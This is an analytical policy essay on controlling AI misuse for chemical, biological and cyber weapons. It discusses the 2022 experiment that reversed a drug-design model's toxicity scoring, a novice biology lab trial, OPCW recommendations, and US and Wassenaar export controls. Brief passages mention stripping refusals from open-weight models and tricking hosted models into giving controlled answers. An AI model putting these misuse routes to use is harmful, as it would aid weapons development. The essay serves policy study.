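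Copying undermines disarmament most directly, because a company that deletes a model's weights cannot prove that no other copy exists. When Russia and the United States destroyed their declared chemical stocks, inspectors could verify how much had been destroyed. Hacking is also harder to disarm because it relies on secrecy. A state can declare its missiles and still have them, but if it reveals the software flaws it exploits, its targets can repair them.

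The number of users also makes screening for AI misuse much harder than a licensing officer's task of deciding whether an ink maker needs four tonnes of thiodiglycol. Suppose 100 million people use a model and one in 100,000, or 1,000 people, is malicious. A screening system that caught all of them but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 honest users would also flag about 100,000 innocent people, roughly 100 for every malicious user.

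Hacking and biology differ most in defensive value. A near-total ban on sarin hardly hinders defenders, but keeping a model like Claude Mythos Preview from everyone would leave the software flaws it can find unrepaired. Help with growing a dangerous pathogen also has defensive uses, such as vaccine research, but far fewer people need it. The taboo against hacking is also weaker. Many governments routinely hack one another, while using AI to make a nerve agent breaks an old and widely accepted prohibition. For both reasons, the analogy fits biological and chemical assistance better than it fits cyberattacks.

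### Is AI too general to control like a weapon?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons on three grounds. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no input that a few states can withhold from everyone else, as they can with plutonium or enriched uranium. And its value rises gradually with its performance, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

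Only part of this objection counts against the chemical comparison. Chlorine also has many uses, and the Chemical Weapons Convention bans hostile purposes rather than the substance itself. The effect of chemical weapons is also a matter of degree, since a larger arsenal can generally do more than a small one.

The point about inputs does apply to AI. Governments that wanted to stop Iraq from making mustard gas could withhold thiodiglycol. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but AI Frontiers cites large-scale smuggling of chips into China and more efficient methods that get better results from the same hardware. On this view, export controls give a government time, and it has to decide how to use it.

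AI Frontiers argues instead for strengthening existing regulators and setting standards, on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration or the International Civil Aviation Organization. That approach makes sense for bank loans and medical devices, but it does less about deliberate misuse, because ransomware gangs do not seek certification as airlines do. Nuclear history may still be useful in a looser way. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), uses that history to warn that unrestrained rivalry speeds the spread of unsafe technology.

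### What great powers have been willing to give up

History gives little support to hopes for an AI version of the Biological Weapons Convention. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) list arms-control agreements since the mid-nineteenth century and find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

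British analysts thought biological weapons would add a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb", and banning them also kept a cheap weapon from poorer states. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited nuclear weapons in orbit after the superpowers had largely lost interest in putting them there. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look workable.

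The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on few cases and loosely defined terms. After states give up a weapon, observers can easily conclude that it was never very powerful or that something else could replace it. Having a substitute also did not stop the Soviet biological programme. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also describe traits that make military AI hard to control, but they propose steps that could make later agreements more likely to succeed.

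The objection also concerns what major powers will give up themselves, whereas the fourth premise requires only that they keep dangerous abilities from others. Emery-Xu and colleagues find strong precedents for that, including the Australia Group. Such arrangements are easier to set up because they protect the lead of the states that run them and need less intrusive inspection. The historical record therefore weakens the case for a ban on AI development and gives some support to shared export controls.

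Those controls depend partly on whether other countries can benefit from AI without receiving the technology itself, a question Emery-Xu and colleagues raise. Countries that could not would resist being shut out. Hosted models meet this condition, but open-weight models make the arrangement much harder to sustain, since running a model takes far less infrastructure than creating it.

Shaw and colleagues question the emphasis on weak actors. They accept that a terrorist group might use AI to overcome barriers to obtaining a weapon, especially in biology, but they do not think this fear should dominate. Nuclear weapons still require fissile material, precision manufacturing and delivery systems. AI may help a technically advanced state that is stuck at one difficult step more than it helps a group starting from nothing.

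If states gain as much from AI as terrorists do, they have less of a shared interest in restricting it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) stress in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, and that this is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. A government that agrees with them might still help to keep terrorists from using AI to design pathogens, but it would probably refuse any rule that slowed its own laboratories.

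### Regulating use and effect

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) respond to the problem of generality by proposing to change what the law measures. American policy has often treated the computing power used in training as a sign of danger, as in a 2023 executive order that set a threshold of 10^26 operations. Gupta and Reddie object that small, specialised systems can be more useful as weapons than large general ones. Ukraine's army, for example, uses modest hardware to run models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models.

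They argue that the law should target "intended use and foreseeable effects, not the hardware". International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already works this way, so it can treat a virus or a piece of code as a weapon. The same kind of rule could therefore cover AI and chemicals, though they have little in common physically.

Under their definition, AI is weaponised if someone intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or to "materially facilitate" either. A system that is immediately capable of these things also counts. To materially facilitate means to substantially reduce the skill, time or resources that an attacker needs. The definition covers models that need only an easy modification, which would probably include a capable open-weight model whose refusals a user can easily remove. It excludes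 a crop-monitoring model that would need extensive retraining before it could find military targets.

Gupta and Reddie would class any system that can write exploits for unknown flaws as a weaponised capability, whatever its developer intends. Their definition is broader than that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which exempts chemicals intended for permitted purposes. Claude Mythos Preview would qualify even when its users were repairing their own software. The definition could still be useful for deciding which models need scrutiny if a separate rule, closer to the treaty's, governed who may use them and for what purposes.

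Regulators would also need good tests. Gupta and Reddie point out that existing tests often measure only whether a model can answer questions about chemical precursors, which is different from designing a workable synthesis. They propose testing what systems can do, in secure facilities independent of the developers, and updating export thresholds as the results change. They concede that developers may tune their models to the tests and that whoever controls the testing gains influence. Testing an open-weight model is of little use unless it happens before release.

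### Agent, precursor, laboratory or adviser?

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing AI as a whole with a weapon as a whole. The rules on chemical and biological weapons treat a nerve agent, an industrial solvent, a laboratory and a chemist differently, and AI resembles each of them in some ways.

If a model is like a chemical or biological agent, the natural rule is a ban with narrow exceptions, as for sarin. Such a ban suits AI tools built for crime, but it would be absurd for a general-purpose model, because nearly all of its uses are peaceful.

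AI has many lawful buyers, so a precursor chemical is a better comparison. Regulators would let the trade continue but require sellers to check the customer and the stated use, and to report large or suspicious orders. Companies that host AI models can do much of this. The comparison fails on quantity, since a factory uses up a precursor such as thiodiglycol and has to order more, while the owner of a single copy of a model's weights can use it indefinitely.

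A laboratory has a fixed location and an operator who can control who enters, keep records and lock the doors. Governments could license the providers of the most capable hosted models, set security standards against theft of the weights and inspect the providers' compliance. Shaw and colleagues describe cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote users, and warn that pairing these with AI could turn biological design into an assisted workflow. In that case, it would make sense to have checks at both the model provider and the laboratory. Publishing the weights removes the provider's check, though the laboratory can still screen its customers.

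The last comparison is between AI and an expert adviser. AI Frontiers notes that training more physicists also makes it easier for a country to build weapons, and that nobody regulates advanced degrees like weapons. That is mostly true, though Britain has vetted many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects since 2007. The law can also punish an expert who knowingly helps a poisoner. A model has no criminal intent to prove, so the equivalent duty would fall on its provider, which would have to refuse certain requests, watch for dangerous patterns of questions and perhaps report them, as banks report suspected money laundering.

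A model can help thousands of people at once, far more than a human adviser could. A human adviser might also go to the police, whereas a downloaded copy of a model does not report misuse to anyone. A hacking system can also carry out much of the attack itself.

The laboratory seems the most useful comparison for hosted models, because it focuses on an operator whom a government can license and inspect. The adviser comparison adds duties about how to handle particular requests. Neither comparison helps much once a model's weights are public. The closest biological parallel may then be a culture that anyone can keep and grow without the skill a real one requires.

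### Pricing the risk

In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) use the economics of pollution, rather than weapons control, as their model. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable open-weight model, and judged that methods borrowed from nuclear inspection were no longer enough to address misuse that no provider can see.

Pan and Cheng treat AI's contribution to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as an externality, a cost that falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. A factory that pollutes a river without paying for the damage has little reason to stop. They suggest a global tax on AI developers and consumers that rises with a product's assessed contribution to those risks. A developer could lower its tax by adding safeguards or restricting access. It could also earn credits, or offsets, by funding nonproliferation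 work or building tools for that work.

Countries that joined the scheme could trade chips freely with one another and impose both tariffs and moderate export controls on those that did not. Pan and Cheng find a legal basis in Resolution 1540 and want governments to affirm that its duties extend to AI. The developers would pay the tax, so it would not depend on criminals' cooperation.

In the simplest version, the annual tax on a model would equal Δ*p* × *H*, where Δ*p* is the increase the model causes in the yearly chance of an attack and *H* is the damage such an attack would do. If *H* is $100 billion, the tax should be $1 million a year for a model that raises the chance by one in 100,000, and $100 million a year for one that raises it by one in 1,000. Evaluators could hardly distinguish these two cases with present tests, and Pan and Cheng admit that the risks may resist precise measurement.

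An error in setting a tax matters more for AI than for carbon. Each extra tonne of carbon does only a little harm, so a government has time to correct a carbon price that is somewhat wrong. But a single release of model weights might contribute to a catastrophe, and raising the tax the following year would not undo the release. A developer that gives its model away also has no sales to tax. A government could charge the developer when it publishes the model, but would have to estimate the harm that every future copy and modification might do.

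## The 2022 drug-discovery experiment and the chemical weapons treaty's response to AI

Estimating that harm requires some idea of how much AI adds to a person's ability to make a weapon. For chemical weapons, the best-known evidence is an experiment by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, described in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). The company had a model that proposed new molecules, predicted how they would behave and favoured those with the best scores. A molecule gained points if it seemed likely to work as a medicine and lost points if it seemed likely to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers reversed the second rule, so that molecules gained points for predicted toxicity.

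In under six hours, the model generated about 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. They included VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, and many unfamiliar molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers, who had spent years in drug discovery, admitted they had hardly thought about this kind of misuse.

The experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a design tool, but much less about how to get a weapon. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and the researchers did not try to work out how to make them. Some of the predictions were probably wrong. A weapon also has to survive storage and reach its victims in a large enough dose, and the toxicity score measured neither. VX was already known, since British chemists had found it in the 1950s, and it is on Schedule 1. Aum Shinrikyo made a small amount without AI and killed a man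 with it in 1994.

A longer list of poisons would have done little to help the sect, whose difficulties were with production and delivery. It could be more useful to a government with experienced chemists and a reason to avoid detection, as the Soviet Union had when it developed the Novichok agents. According to OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thousands of possible compounds related to the known agents may be about as lethal but fall outside current controls. The general purpose criterion would still ban their use as weapons, but a laboratory might struggle to identify them.

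### What a laboratory trial measured

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

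The tasks imitated building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group had made them.

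| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |
| Core-task completion the researchers had planned for | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core-task completion that outside experts and forecasters predicted | 12.0% | 27.0% |

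On the main measure, AI made no detectable difference. But so few people finished that one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal. The statistical range for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to more than two and a half times it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have missed the effect nearly two-thirds of the time. The result therefore rules out the very large effect that some people feared, but not a moderate one.

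There were some signs of a moderate effect. People with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

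The models did worst at assembling DNA, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

### From mid-2025 models to those of late 2026

The physical work has changed less than the models have, and a better model still can't do it. The trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, which made the task easier than it would be for an attacker. The Belfer Center at Harvard still lists trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental testing among the barriers to misuse.

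But newer models and specialised tools can reduce errors such as wrong DNA sequences. Novices are also getting more practice with AI than the trial's participants, who each received four hours of training. The later study that Bengio and colleagues cite, in which models without safeguards gave substantial help, also suggests that AI can help more than the trial found. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case. Models of late 2026 probably help more than those in the trial did, but the trial can't show how much more.

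AI developers handle this uncertainty with risk thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger protections. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers help with known kinds of weapon, and its higher one covers novel weapons. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with the protections tied to the lower threshold, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

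Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, performed poorly. Anthropic had been cautious because it could not rule out a serious effect. The model's poor showing does not establish that the company was too cautious, since the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

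A threshold classification is a decision about precautions, so it doesn't give a success rate like those in the trial. Developers also write the thresholds and mostly judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. The Belfer Center considers this too dependent on voluntary restraint and points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release.

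### What the OPCW working group found and recommended

The Director-General of the OPCW set up a working group on AI in 2024, and its 15 members, from 14 countries, studied the subject in 2025. Their report, published in March 2026, makes 16 recommendations. Many concern the organisation's own use of AI, such as processing governments' declarations and training inspectors with simulated chemical plants.

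The working group was more concerned about AI being misused to make chemicals than to invent them. Chemists plan a synthesis by working backwards from the molecule they want to simpler ingredients that they can buy or make. AI tools can now propose synthesis routes and suggest reaction conditions, which replaces some of the planning that used to require experience, though users must still obtain controlled ingredients and equipment. Companies sell some of these tools online with little or no check on the buyer, and anyone can download others and run them privately.

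Automated laboratories could remove some of the remaining practical work. The working group cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories, where robots carry out remote customers' experiments. In self-driving laboratories, software also chooses each experiment based on the results of the last. Someone who combined a synthesis-planning tool with one of these services could in principle obtain a complex molecule without handling any chemicals. Monitoring purchases of precursors and equipment would then reveal only part of the activity. For now, these laboratories are most common in advanced research, so governments have some time to set rules for them.

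The working group wants the OPCW to keep an up-to-date list of vendors that offer AI tools for planning syntheses, especially tools that anyone can use without an identity check. The organisation would then tell the vendors about the treaty and encourage them to adopt safeguards. The group considered measures including checking users' identities and purposes, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

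Such outreach could help where a vendor hasn't thought about chemical weapons, as Urbina and colleagues say they hadn't. It may achieve little with a firm that fears losing customers to a less careful rival, or with developers of a free downloadable tool, who have no user accounts to check.

The group also recommends a list of warning signs to help national authorities recognise the misuse of AI. It offers four possible entries:

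- someone acquires or makes toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason;
- a user of a synthesis-planning service makes unusual patterns of requests;
- someone hides their identity while making sensitive requests;
- someone works rapidly through new precursors with no clear commercial or scientific purpose.

A police force or customs office might notice the first of these. The others mostly appear in the records of the companies that run the tools, and neither the OPCW nor most national authorities can routinely see those records. Honest chemists will also trigger some of the signs, since a pesticide company has good reason to study toxic molecules and may hide its searches from competitors. The OPCW working group suggests developing the list in workshops with national experts and updating it as the technology changes. To be useful, the list would also need a rule about who must report what,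 and to whom.

Another recommendation comes close to repeating the 2022 experiment for defensive purposes. The OPCW would explore using AI to map the chemicals related to known warfare agents, predict how toxic and detectable they are, and look for ways to make them from uncontrolled ingredients. This could help its laboratories prepare for a new agent like Novichok before one appears. The results would also be valuable to a weapons programme, so the OPCW would have to protect them from theft as carefully as it protects samples of the agents.

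### Does the ban cover a model or a design?

The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions designed to release them, and equipment designed for use directly with those munitions. It does not cover AI models or designs for molecules, however poisonous the molecules would be. Someone who kept the 40,000 designs from the 2022 experiment on a laptop would therefore not possess a chemical weapon under the treaty.

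But the treaty also forbids certain conduct. Under Article I, members may not "develop" chemical weapons or help anyone, in any way, to do what the treaty prohibits. If an army told its scientists to search for a new battlefield nerve agent with a model, that would arguably count as development even before anyone made the agent. The same search would be lawful if its purpose were to prepare detectors or antidotes. The purpose-based ban can therefore apply to how people use a model, even though the model is not a weapon.

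It is much less clear how the ban applies to a developer that publishes a capable tool knowing that a few people may misuse it. The treaty does not specify how much someone must know to count as assisting. If publication alone counted as assistance, many chemistry textbook writers would also be guilty. Any case against a private developer would also fall under national law, where a prosecutor would normally have to prove that the developer knew about the weapon or intended to help with it.

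The working group accepts that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, though it thinks the organisation could help write certification standards. The OPCW cannot order a developer to test a model, add a filter, hand over its records or withdraw a product. Its routine inspections cover chemical plants, not data centres. A state could perhaps ask for a challenge inspection of a laboratory it suspected of designing weapons with AI, but the inspectors would be investigating another government's compliance, and they might find only encrypted files.

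National governments are better placed to compel developers. The United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, are parties to the treaty. Either could legally require developers to test their models for chemical-weapons risks or to check their customers.

### How US weapons controls already reach AI

The United States already has some of the powers it would need. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described the export rules as they stood under President Biden. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers catch-all controls on weapons programmes. These cover software and technology as well as goods, so they can apply to an AI model that is not on any control list. An exporter counts as knowing about a weapons use if one is highly probable, even if the exporter deliberately avoided the facts.

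The knowledge test could have more force for hosted AI models than it has in the chemicals trade. A company that sells thiodiglycol usually has only the buyer's account of how it will be used, while a company that hosts a model has, or could have, a written record of everything the customer asked. If those requests plainly concerned a nerve agent and the company kept serving the customer, it would find it hard to claim that it didn't know.

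A second rule restricts people instead of goods. "US persons", a category that includes companies, may not support the development of these weapons anywhere in the world. An American chemist abroad who used a Chinese open-weight model to help a foreign government make a nerve agent would break American law, even though no American product was involved. The rule is one of the few existing controls that still work after a model is free to download, because it does not depend on controlling the model.

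If a foreign colleague did the same work in the same office, neither rule would normally apply, since neither the person nor the model is American. CSET also notes that the rules do not cover activity wholly inside the United States with no foreign person involved. That activity is left to the ordinary criminal law against chemical weapons. A company that has no reason to suspect its customer does not break the catch-all rule by answering an innocent-looking question.

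Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues for reading export controls more broadly, so that some of a model's answers count as controlled exports. American law restricts technical information about weapons and dual-use goods based on its content, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested the idea with an expert in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's arms export rules. In response to plain questions, models from four leading American developers each produced information that would probably be controlled in at least one category of military equipment. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct.

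On this reading, the exporter is the company that runs the model, and civil penalties could apply even if a user tricked the model into answering. The same answer might be lawful for a Canadian in Canada, need a licence for a South African living in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Yet chatbot providers seldom have reliable information about their users' nationality. The rules exempt published information, but a model can combine published facts into guidance that nobody has published.

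Other lawyers are less sure that the law goes that far. Lawfare, a website on national security law, agrees that a model's answers are arguably controlled "technology" but notes that export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that they did not already clearly cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, prompted by the government's order against two Anthropic models that June, also treats the question as unsettled. The narrower catch-all rule therefore seems the safer basis for acting against someone who knowingly helps a weapons programme.

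### When the controls obstruct safety testing

The same rules can get in the way of people trying to prevent misuse. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) trace the problem to the "deemed export" rule. If an American shares controlled information with a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats it as an export to the foreigner's country. To find out whether a model could help with a biological weapon, testers have to ask it for this kind of information, and many of the people best able to judge the answers are not American.

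If a Canadian scientist at a San Francisco AI company writes test questions about making ricin and a British colleague reads the results, each exchange could count as an export. An export licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in a few weeks. They can delay the release, leave out the foreign experts or risk breaking the law.

How serious this is depends on which rules apply. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company can share some biological information with citizens of Australia Group countries without a licence, which would cover many of the experts it might want. The ITAR is stricter because its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not extend to controlled information about biological agents.

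Another concern is that, under the rule for US persons, a tester who gets a model to describe steps towards a weapon might seem to be assisting in the weapon's design. Bloomfield and colleagues think this reading is plainly wrong, but they want BIS to say so because the penalties include prison.

OpenAI has made the same complaint. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, the company's chief global affairs officer asked for general permission to do chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear safety work with vetted staff, without a separate licence for each case (Lehane, 2025). The request was one of many in the letter, including faster permits for power lines and protection from state AI laws, so it shows that the rules inconvenience a large developer but not that they have made its models less safe.

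The legal argument is convincing, but Bloomfield and colleagues do not describe a test that a company delayed or cut short. They also mention a partial remedy, since both agencies can already issue multi-year authorisations covering repeated exchanges with named foreign experts. A company that plans ahead could avoid much of the delay, but it would still have trouble bringing in a new expert at short notice.

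They also do not want to abolish the controls. A developer that might be liable when its public model gives controlled information to foreigners has a good reason to find out beforehand what the model can do. This fits the argument in Just Security, which also draws on the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work. The government could hold companies responsible for what their models output to strangers and still make it easier for them to show the same material to vetted testers.

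Bloomfield and colleagues propose clear guidance, faster decisions and a narrow exemption for safety testing. To qualify, an organisation might have to screen its staff, use foreign experts only from low-risk countries, keep records for the government and accept audits. These conditions matter because the exemption would let more people see detailed information about weapons. Neither agency appears to have adopted the exemption.

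## Export controls on hacking software under the Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments have already tried to license exports of hacking software under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, the Western system for keeping sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc. When the United States first proposed licensing these exports, computer security researchers objected much as biosecurity testers now object to the deemed export rule.

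The arrangement's 42 members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but it is not a binding treaty, and each member issues or refuses licences under its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* explains that members take all decisions by consensus and keep their discussions confidential. They tell one another about certain refusals, but one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse.

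Israel, home to several of the best-known spyware companies, is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, though it bases its own controls on the Arrangement's lists. China is not a member either. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), China applied to join in the 2000s, but its application stalled because members were concerned about its record on proliferation.

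Russia, as a member, can veto any change. SIPRI reports that Russia has been blocking new entries, and that several major proposals have failed since 2022. Members still agreed on smaller matters in December 2025, such as entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Their next annual meeting is due in December 2026.

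Other governments have begun to work around the veto. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* describes a growing number of states, and the European Union, adopting the blocked controls on their own. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the EU's latest update added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips. American and allied officials have discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). A Wassenaar entry for AI models would need Russia's consent, so parallel national rules seem more likely.

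### What the 2013 entries controlled

Wassenaar members first added hacking tools to their export control list in December 2013. The Export Compliance Training Institute traces the entries to proposals by France and Britain. Researchers had found governments using European surveillance software against dissidents.

The entries depend on a two-part definition of "intrusion software". The program must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. It must also extract or alter data, or change another program's normal execution path so that the other program runs instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse-engineering tools.

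Many ordinary exploits meet both parts. An exploit for a modern phone usually has to get past the phone's memory protections and make the phone run instructions supplied from outside, whether a spy or a security tester wrote the exploit.

The controls, however, covered systems and software for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communicating with it, but not intrusion software itself. A government that bought spyware would typically receive a console for building the malicious program, installing it on a target's phone and controlling it remotely. The console needed an export licence, but the program on the phone did not.

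A Wassenaar Arrangement presentation gives two reasons for not controlling intrusion software itself. Each instance is different, which makes it hard to list. And if the malware needed a licence, anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border might be breaking export law. The digital rights group Access Now thought so many people misunderstood the rules partly because the definition of intrusion software was separate from the controlled items.

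The drafters also controlled "technology" for developing intrusion software. In export law, technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A researcher's notes on how to build an exploit could therefore need an export licence even though the exploit itself did not.

### The American proposal of 2015

Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in a router made by a private company in Shenzhen, China. She has written an exploit to prove that the flaw is serious and kept notes on how it works. She has also written a test program that generates versions of the exploit and delivers them to different models of the router. She wants to send all of this to the manufacturer.

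The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) proposed requiring a licence to export controlled hacking tools and technology anywhere except Canada. It expressly covered penetration-testing products, which security teams use to attack their own networks, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything with zero-day capability, and they could ask applicants for source code. Exporters would still need a licence to supply subsidiaries of American companies and some partners in friendly countries, but they could expect a more favourable review.

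Under the proposal, the researcher could have sent the manufacturer the bare exploit, but she would have needed a licence to send her notes and test program. The government would probably have refused the licence because the manufacturer did not yet know about the flaw. Export rules exempt published information, so it would have been easier for her to post everything on a public website, where criminals could read it, than to send it to the company that could repair the flaw.

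BIS received almost 300 comments. Many commenters called the entries too broad and technically inaccurate, or complained about the burden of licensing legitimate work. Others warned that the control on technology could cripple research. The rule never took effect, so these were mostly predictions, but the controls were already causing trouble elsewhere. In 2015 HP dropped its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because the Wassenaar rules made it legally difficult to handle exploits. The contest paid researchers to reveal flaws that manufacturers could then fix.

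Some critics had a commercial interest. According to Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017), many people on the offensive side of the industry simply wanted to keep developing and selling their tools. The article presents the harm to defenders as more serious. The old wording could make it harder for people to report flaws or to share the control tools of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) with others trying to shut the botnets down.

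### The 2017 changes and the 2021 rule

The United States dropped its proposal and renegotiated with the other members in 2016 and 2017. In December 2017, the members agreed to narrow the software entry to tools for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software. They also excluded products that only provide basic software updates.

For researchers, the most important change was an exemption for technology shared for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The exemption covered the Chicago researcher's notes but not her test program, because it applied only to technology and the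 program is software.

The United States adopted the revised entries in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). They took effect on 7 March 2022, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Exporters still need a licence for every country except Canada unless an exception applies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2021). The new rule created a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE).

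ACE allows exports to most countries but excludes a few under embargo. It restricts sales to the governments of many other countries, and to private buyers in a smaller group that includes China and Russia. Those private buyers can still receive controlled items for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies can also receive most of the hacking items for other purposes. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorisation.

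The table shows what each version would mean for the Chicago researcher.

| What she sends, and to whom | 2015 US proposal | 2017 Wassenaar text | 2021 US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her notes, to the manufacturer in China | Licence | Exempt | Exempt |
| Her test program, to the manufacturer | Licence | Controlled | No licence, under ACE |
| Her test program, to a Chinese government response team | Licence | Controlled | Licence |
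| Her notes, to a researcher in China with no role in the repair | Licence | Controlled | Licence |
| Her notes, to a researcher in the Netherlands with no role in the repair | Licence | Controlled | No licence, under ACE, unless she has reason to expect unauthorised use |

This is much better for defenders, but it does not keep the flaw from the Chinese government. Since September 2021, Chinese law has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Some leakage of this kind is unavoidable if an exemption for disclosure is to protect users of foreign products.

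The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the 2021 rule to produce only 170 more licence applications a year, at a total paperwork cost of $2,520. That cost covers the time needed to fill in the forms, but not the work of finding out whether a licence is necessary, which can fall on many organisations. Goodwin's *Commerce to Impose Long-Anticipated Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items* (2021) lists antivirus developers, research organisations and forensic specialists among those the rule might affect.

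DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls ACE "highly fact-specific" and says it will probably help with only a narrow subset of exports. Law firms have an interest in making rules sound difficult, but the Chicago researcher would have to know which group a country belongs to and whether a recipient works for its government. An independent researcher who can't pay someone to check, as a large company can, may not report the flaw.

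### Did the controls reduce spyware sales?

Spyware companies and their government customers keep their dealings secret, so the evidence on the controls is mostly indirect. In Europe, the controls gave authorities a power that some were slow to use. The EU put the 2013 entries into force at the end of 2014, and Italy then gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad export licence. Italy revoked the licence only in 2016, after leaked emails exposed the company's sales to repressive governments. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware company FinFisher, which was already insolvent, with selling to Turkey without a licence.

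The best-known American action used a different power, the Commerce Department's Entity List, to which Israel's NSO Group and three other companies were added in November 2021. According to Suderman's *US puts new controls on Israeli spyware company NSO Group*, the listing limits their access to American components and technology by requiring a licence for exports to them. NSO makes Pegasus, which can read the contents of a phone and turn the phone into a recording device. Foreign governments had used NSO's spyware against journalists, activists and officials. The listing did not restrict NSO's sales to other countries.

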